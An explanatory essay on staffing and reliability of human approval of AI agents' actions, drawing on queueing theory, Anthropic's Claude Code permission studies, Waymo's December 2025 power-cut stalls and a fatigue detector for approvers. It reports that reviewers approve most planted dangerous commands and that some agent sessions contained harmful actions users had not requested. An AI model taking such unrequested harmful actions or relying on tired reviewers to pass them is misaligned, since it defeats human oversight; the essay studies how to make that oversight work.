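The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, independently of each other and at a steady average rate. It also assumes that one reviewer answers them in order without breaks, that nobody withdraws a request, and that decision times follow an exponential distribution, with most short and a few long. The waits are long-run averages. At 27 requests an hour, if the reviewer started with an empty queue, waits would be shorter than these averages for much of a 12-hour shift, but she would leave a backlog for the next person.

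A few long decisions lengthen the average wait even if the average decision time stays the same. Suppose 19 requests in 20 take one minute each, and the other takes 21 minutes because the reviewer has to phone a supplier. The average decision still takes two minutes, but at 20 requests an hour the average wait rises from 4 minutes to 11.5, because other requests wait during the phone call. A company could avoid much of the extra wait by passing long questions to a second person.

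LeadDev's *Orchestrate a team of agents to reduce on-call burden* (2026) claims that queueing theory confirms Google's norm of two incidents a shift. But two six-hour incidents would fill a 12-hour shift, and if that were the average, the theory would predict a queue that grows without limit. The norm works only as a maximum that most shifts stay well below.

At 20 requests an hour, one arrives every three minutes, so the reviewer is working a staffed shift and can't sleep or go out. For someone on call from home, the number of interruptions matters more than the time spent answering, because six questions spread over a night could ruin her sleep even though they take only 12 minutes in total to answer.

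### How often people approve what they should refuse

A reviewer who keeps up with the queue may still answer badly. In a 2015 study at a children's hospital, Bonafide and colleagues used video to time nurses' responses to monitor alarms. Nurses responded more slowly when they had recently been exposed to more alarms that needed no action, though this finding doesn't show whether they made the right decisions. The evidence is weaker from security operations centers, where analysts watch for attacks on computer systems. HackerNoon's essay cites a survey in which 82% of analysts were concerned that they might be missing real threats among the alerts, but that figure measures concern rather than missed threats.

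Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan gives people more to disagree with, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that people consider larger questions more carefully.

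Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment and didn't know which behavior the study measured. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check, which Anthropic now uses in place of most permission requests, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

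The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The low early rate is more worrying than the fall, because it means that asking fewer questions wouldn't be enough to make their answers reliable. Mitchell and colleagues suggest one reason is that people tend to make routine decisions quickly and automatically, and don't easily switch to slower reasoning in the middle of a task. Similarly, participants in Yan's experiment approved many unwanted actions even though they supervised only 18 in total.

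One reason for caution is that Anthropic published these results to justify making its automated check the default. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, and a finance manager responsible for $48,000 would presumably look more carefully. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which could explain part of the fall.

Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety system flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which mode to work in, and a model graded the harm, so the automated check may not account for the whole difference.

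Many users avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands. A finance team can't turn off a company's approval rule so easily, but a manager can get a similar result by approving everything.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

The queue formula assumes that requests arrive independently. On 20 December 2025, many of the requests from Waymo's driverless taxis had the same cause. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city.

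Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a power cut. The power cut caused a spike in confirmation requests. Staff fell behind, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. A Waymo director testified that the cars coped in the early stages and that the trouble grew as the power cut continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

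*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the city used Waymo's data to count nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Some other accounts give a similar figure for the number of stalled cars, but one car could stop several times. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, lists at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car by hand. Waymo's cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

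The overload also held up people trying to report the problem. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests had delayed answers on the hotline too. An on-call chain that carries both agents' questions and outage alerts could fail in the same way if a page about a failed server has to wait behind a hundred routine confirmations.

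Waymo eventually paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park so it could bring them back to its depots in waves. It has since begun sending cars information about regional power cuts, which should let them cross dark intersections with fewer questions. It has also set up a system for ranking operational problems.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles worldwide, or roughly 43 vehicles per person. The staff don't watch the cars continuously and respond only when a car sends a request. About two weeks after giving these figures, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars at a city hearing in March 2026. The published figures date from two months after the power cut, so they don't show how many people were answering requests from San Francisco's cars that night.

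A ratio like this can be manageable on an ordinary day. In an invented example, each of 43 cars asks for help once every two hours, and each answer takes a minute. One remote worker is then busy for about 22 minutes an hour. If every car asks four times an hour during a power cut, the work takes 172 minutes an hour, almost three times what one person can do, so even staffing for twice the average load would not be enough.

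Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars quoted by Fortune (2025), called the stoppage an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems fair, because the designers intended the cars to ask for help when uncertain. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution early in its deployment, and it is now adapting them to a much larger fleet.

Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, asks whether a car waiting for help keeps moving safely, reaches a safe stopping place, or pauses where it is. Pausing was a poor default for when no one answered, because a car stopped in an intersection blocks everyone else. Holding a payment usually does far less harm, so an accounts-payable agent can cope with a backlog of unanswered questions that Waymo's cars couldn't.

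Agents that pay suppliers can still raise many questions at once. If two banks merge, for example, 200 suppliers might get new account numbers on the same night. If each change raises a question, a finance manager who starts at 02:10 and spends two minutes on each will finish at 08:50, shortly before the office opens. She is more likely to start approving them without looking than to check all 200.

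### A detector for tired approvers

Sato's Human Escalation Mechanism includes a detector for approvers who have stopped paying attention. Before the software accepts an approval, it scores the approver from 0 to 1 on each of five signals and takes a weighted average. The table shows one example with the default weights.

| Signal | Weight | When the signal is 0 | Example | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
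| Response time | 0.25 | Answers take less than 3 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| Variety of answers | 0.20 | The last ten answers are identical | 0 | 0 |
| Written reasons | 0.20 | The person gives none of the recommended reasons | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Time on duty | 0.20 | The session has passed the company's maximum length | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Emotional state | 0.15 | Response times vary widely, written reasons sound negative, and the person reports a problem | 1 | 0.15 |
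| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.33 |

The score of 0.33 is below the default floor of 0.40. The detector also requires at least one further sign: answers that have become more than 60% faster than the person's usual speed in that session, three approvals in a row in under ten seconds each, or written reasons for fewer than 10% of the approvals that should have them. The person in the example is answering in under three seconds, so the detector would probably act. It warns the person and blocks their approvals for 30 minutes, but they can still refuse a request, redirect the agent or end its session.

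Sato describes the thresholds as "calibrated for general enterprise deployment" but cites no data or study. He lets companies set the floor between 0.20 and 0.60, and leaves open how to adjust the thresholds for countries with different workplace safety laws. So the thresholds are best treated as guesses for a company to test.

Some of the signals could easily mislead. If 97% of requests deserve approval, a careful reviewer's last ten answers will all be approvals about 74% of the time, but the detector counts this against her. It could also miss a careless reviewer. Someone who is just starting a shift and shows no signs of distress gets full marks for time on duty and emotional state, which already add up to 0.35. If this person approves everything within two seconds but types "looks fine" for three requests in ten, the score is 0.41 and the approvals continue. Anthropic's testers also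 missed most dangerous commands early on, so a detector that mainly looks for tired or hurried people would miss much of the problem.

Another rule is meant to stop an attacker from using the rest period to block legitimate approvals. If more than 40% of the requests that lowered the score came from one agent session in the past 15 minutes, the software must send an alert instead of enforcing the rest. This seems to conflict with Sato's example, in which a single purchasing agent sends 47 requests in 90 minutes and the approver has to rest. If those requests came from one session, the rule would cancel the rest in the case the detector is meant for.

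Requests keep arriving while a reviewer rests. If 20 arrive an hour, ten are waiting after a 30-minute rest. A reviewer who can answer 30 an hour then needs about an hour to clear the backlog, because new requests keep coming. If 27 arrive an hour, 13 or 14 are waiting, and the same reviewer needs about four and a half hours. The pressure to hurry would therefore be greatest just after the rest.

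Sato requires a second person who can receive requests during the rest, and the software must show any pending requests to the first person again afterwards. But he has no rule for pausing deadlines during the rest. A request with a 30-minute deadline that arrives as the rest begins would expire as the rest ends, then pass to someone who may know less about it. At night, the company would also wake a second person so that the first could rest. Forced rests may prevent some careless approvals, but a company that regularly needs them has too few reviewers or too many questions.

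### Ways to reduce the load

Grouping requests helps most when they share a cause. LeadDev gives the example of one database failure that sets off 50 separate pages, which software should combine into one. Repairing the database clears all 50. Questions about payments are harder to combine, because each of the 200 suppliers still needs a correct account number. The manager could confirm the bank merger and the new numbering scheme once. The software could then compare each account with the bank's published list and ask separately about any that don't match. Without this comparison, a fraudster could hide a false account in the group and get it approved with the rest.

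A company could also limit how many questions each agent may ask. Sato's protocol does this only for the requests its software sends when an agent departs from its declared plan. After five such requests from one session in ten minutes, the software combines the rest into a single review. But that still allows 30 requests an hour, so if each takes two minutes to review, one agent could keep a reviewer fully occupied. A company with 50 agents would also need to limit their combined total. An agent that has reached its limit should hold the action and add the question to a list for later. Grave and urgent questions should be exempt, because an agent may reach its limit before its most important question comes up.

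Daytime queues protect people's sleep but don't reduce the number of questions. If agents queued 100 requests an hour for 12 hours overnight, the finance team would face 40 hours of work in the morning. A daytime queue suits a company that gets a handful of questions each night. A company that gets hundreds also has to group questions or improve its rules, or it will still be working through the night's backlog as the day's questions pile up.

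At 27 requests an hour, adding a second reviewer who shares the queue cuts the average wait from 18 minutes to about 30 seconds. Four reviewers could handle the 100 requests an hour in the opening example with an average wait of about two minutes. But under Google's limit of one week on call in every four, keeping four people on duty around the clock takes 16 people.

Adding reviewers does less to improve accuracy. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and judged independently, requiring both to approve would catch about 25% but would double the work. In practice, the bystander effect might make each person less careful. HackerNoon's essay makes a similar objection to adding approvers.

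The most useful long-term remedy is probably to turn answers into rules, as Waymo is doing with its information about power cuts. The rules would have to settle 80% of requests to reduce 100 an hour to the 20 that one reviewer can handle with short waits. That is a lot, but agents tend to ask the same kinds of question repeatedly. As with standing approvals, the company should not turn approvals into rules automatically, because some may reflect the reviewer's fatigue. Someone should choose which answers to turn into rules during working hours, check how the earlier decisions turned out, and test each new rule on old cases. They should also review the rules that make agents ask, since a confirmation that was sensible for five agents may be unmanageable for 500.

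### Measuring whether a rotation is overloaded

Waiting times and missed deadlines show when people are answering too slowly, but not whether their answers are right. An overloaded team may answer quickly but carelessly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this kind of overload can be present long before a visible failure. Mistakes are also too rare to be a useful warning. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a team that gets 100 requests a day would see one about every ten days, and if it approved one by mistake, it might not find out for months.

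A better measurement is the share of canaries (planted errors) that people catch at different workloads. The company could plant requests to pay accounts that don't match the supplier's record, and make sure approving one has no effect. It should spread them randomly across quiet and busy shifts. If people catch 90% in quiet shifts and 75% in busy ones, the rotation is overloaded even if every answer is on time. If they catch few in both, reducing the load won't be enough, and the company has to improve the requests or the review process.

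The company would need about 100 planted errors at each of two workloads to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 75% in the share that reviewers catch. At one per shift and two shifts a day, that takes a little over three months. The company should also plant some unusual requests that deserve approval, since a tired reviewer could catch every error by refusing everything. It should use the results to set staffing and not to punish individuals, or reviewers will start looking for the test cases instead of judging the requests.

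A team's limit for a given kind of question is the highest workload at which people still catch most of the errors and meet the deadlines. It may be well below the 20 questions an hour at which waits are still short. The company should measure the limit separately for people who are awake on a shift and people who answer from bed, and measure it again whenever it adds agents or changes their model.
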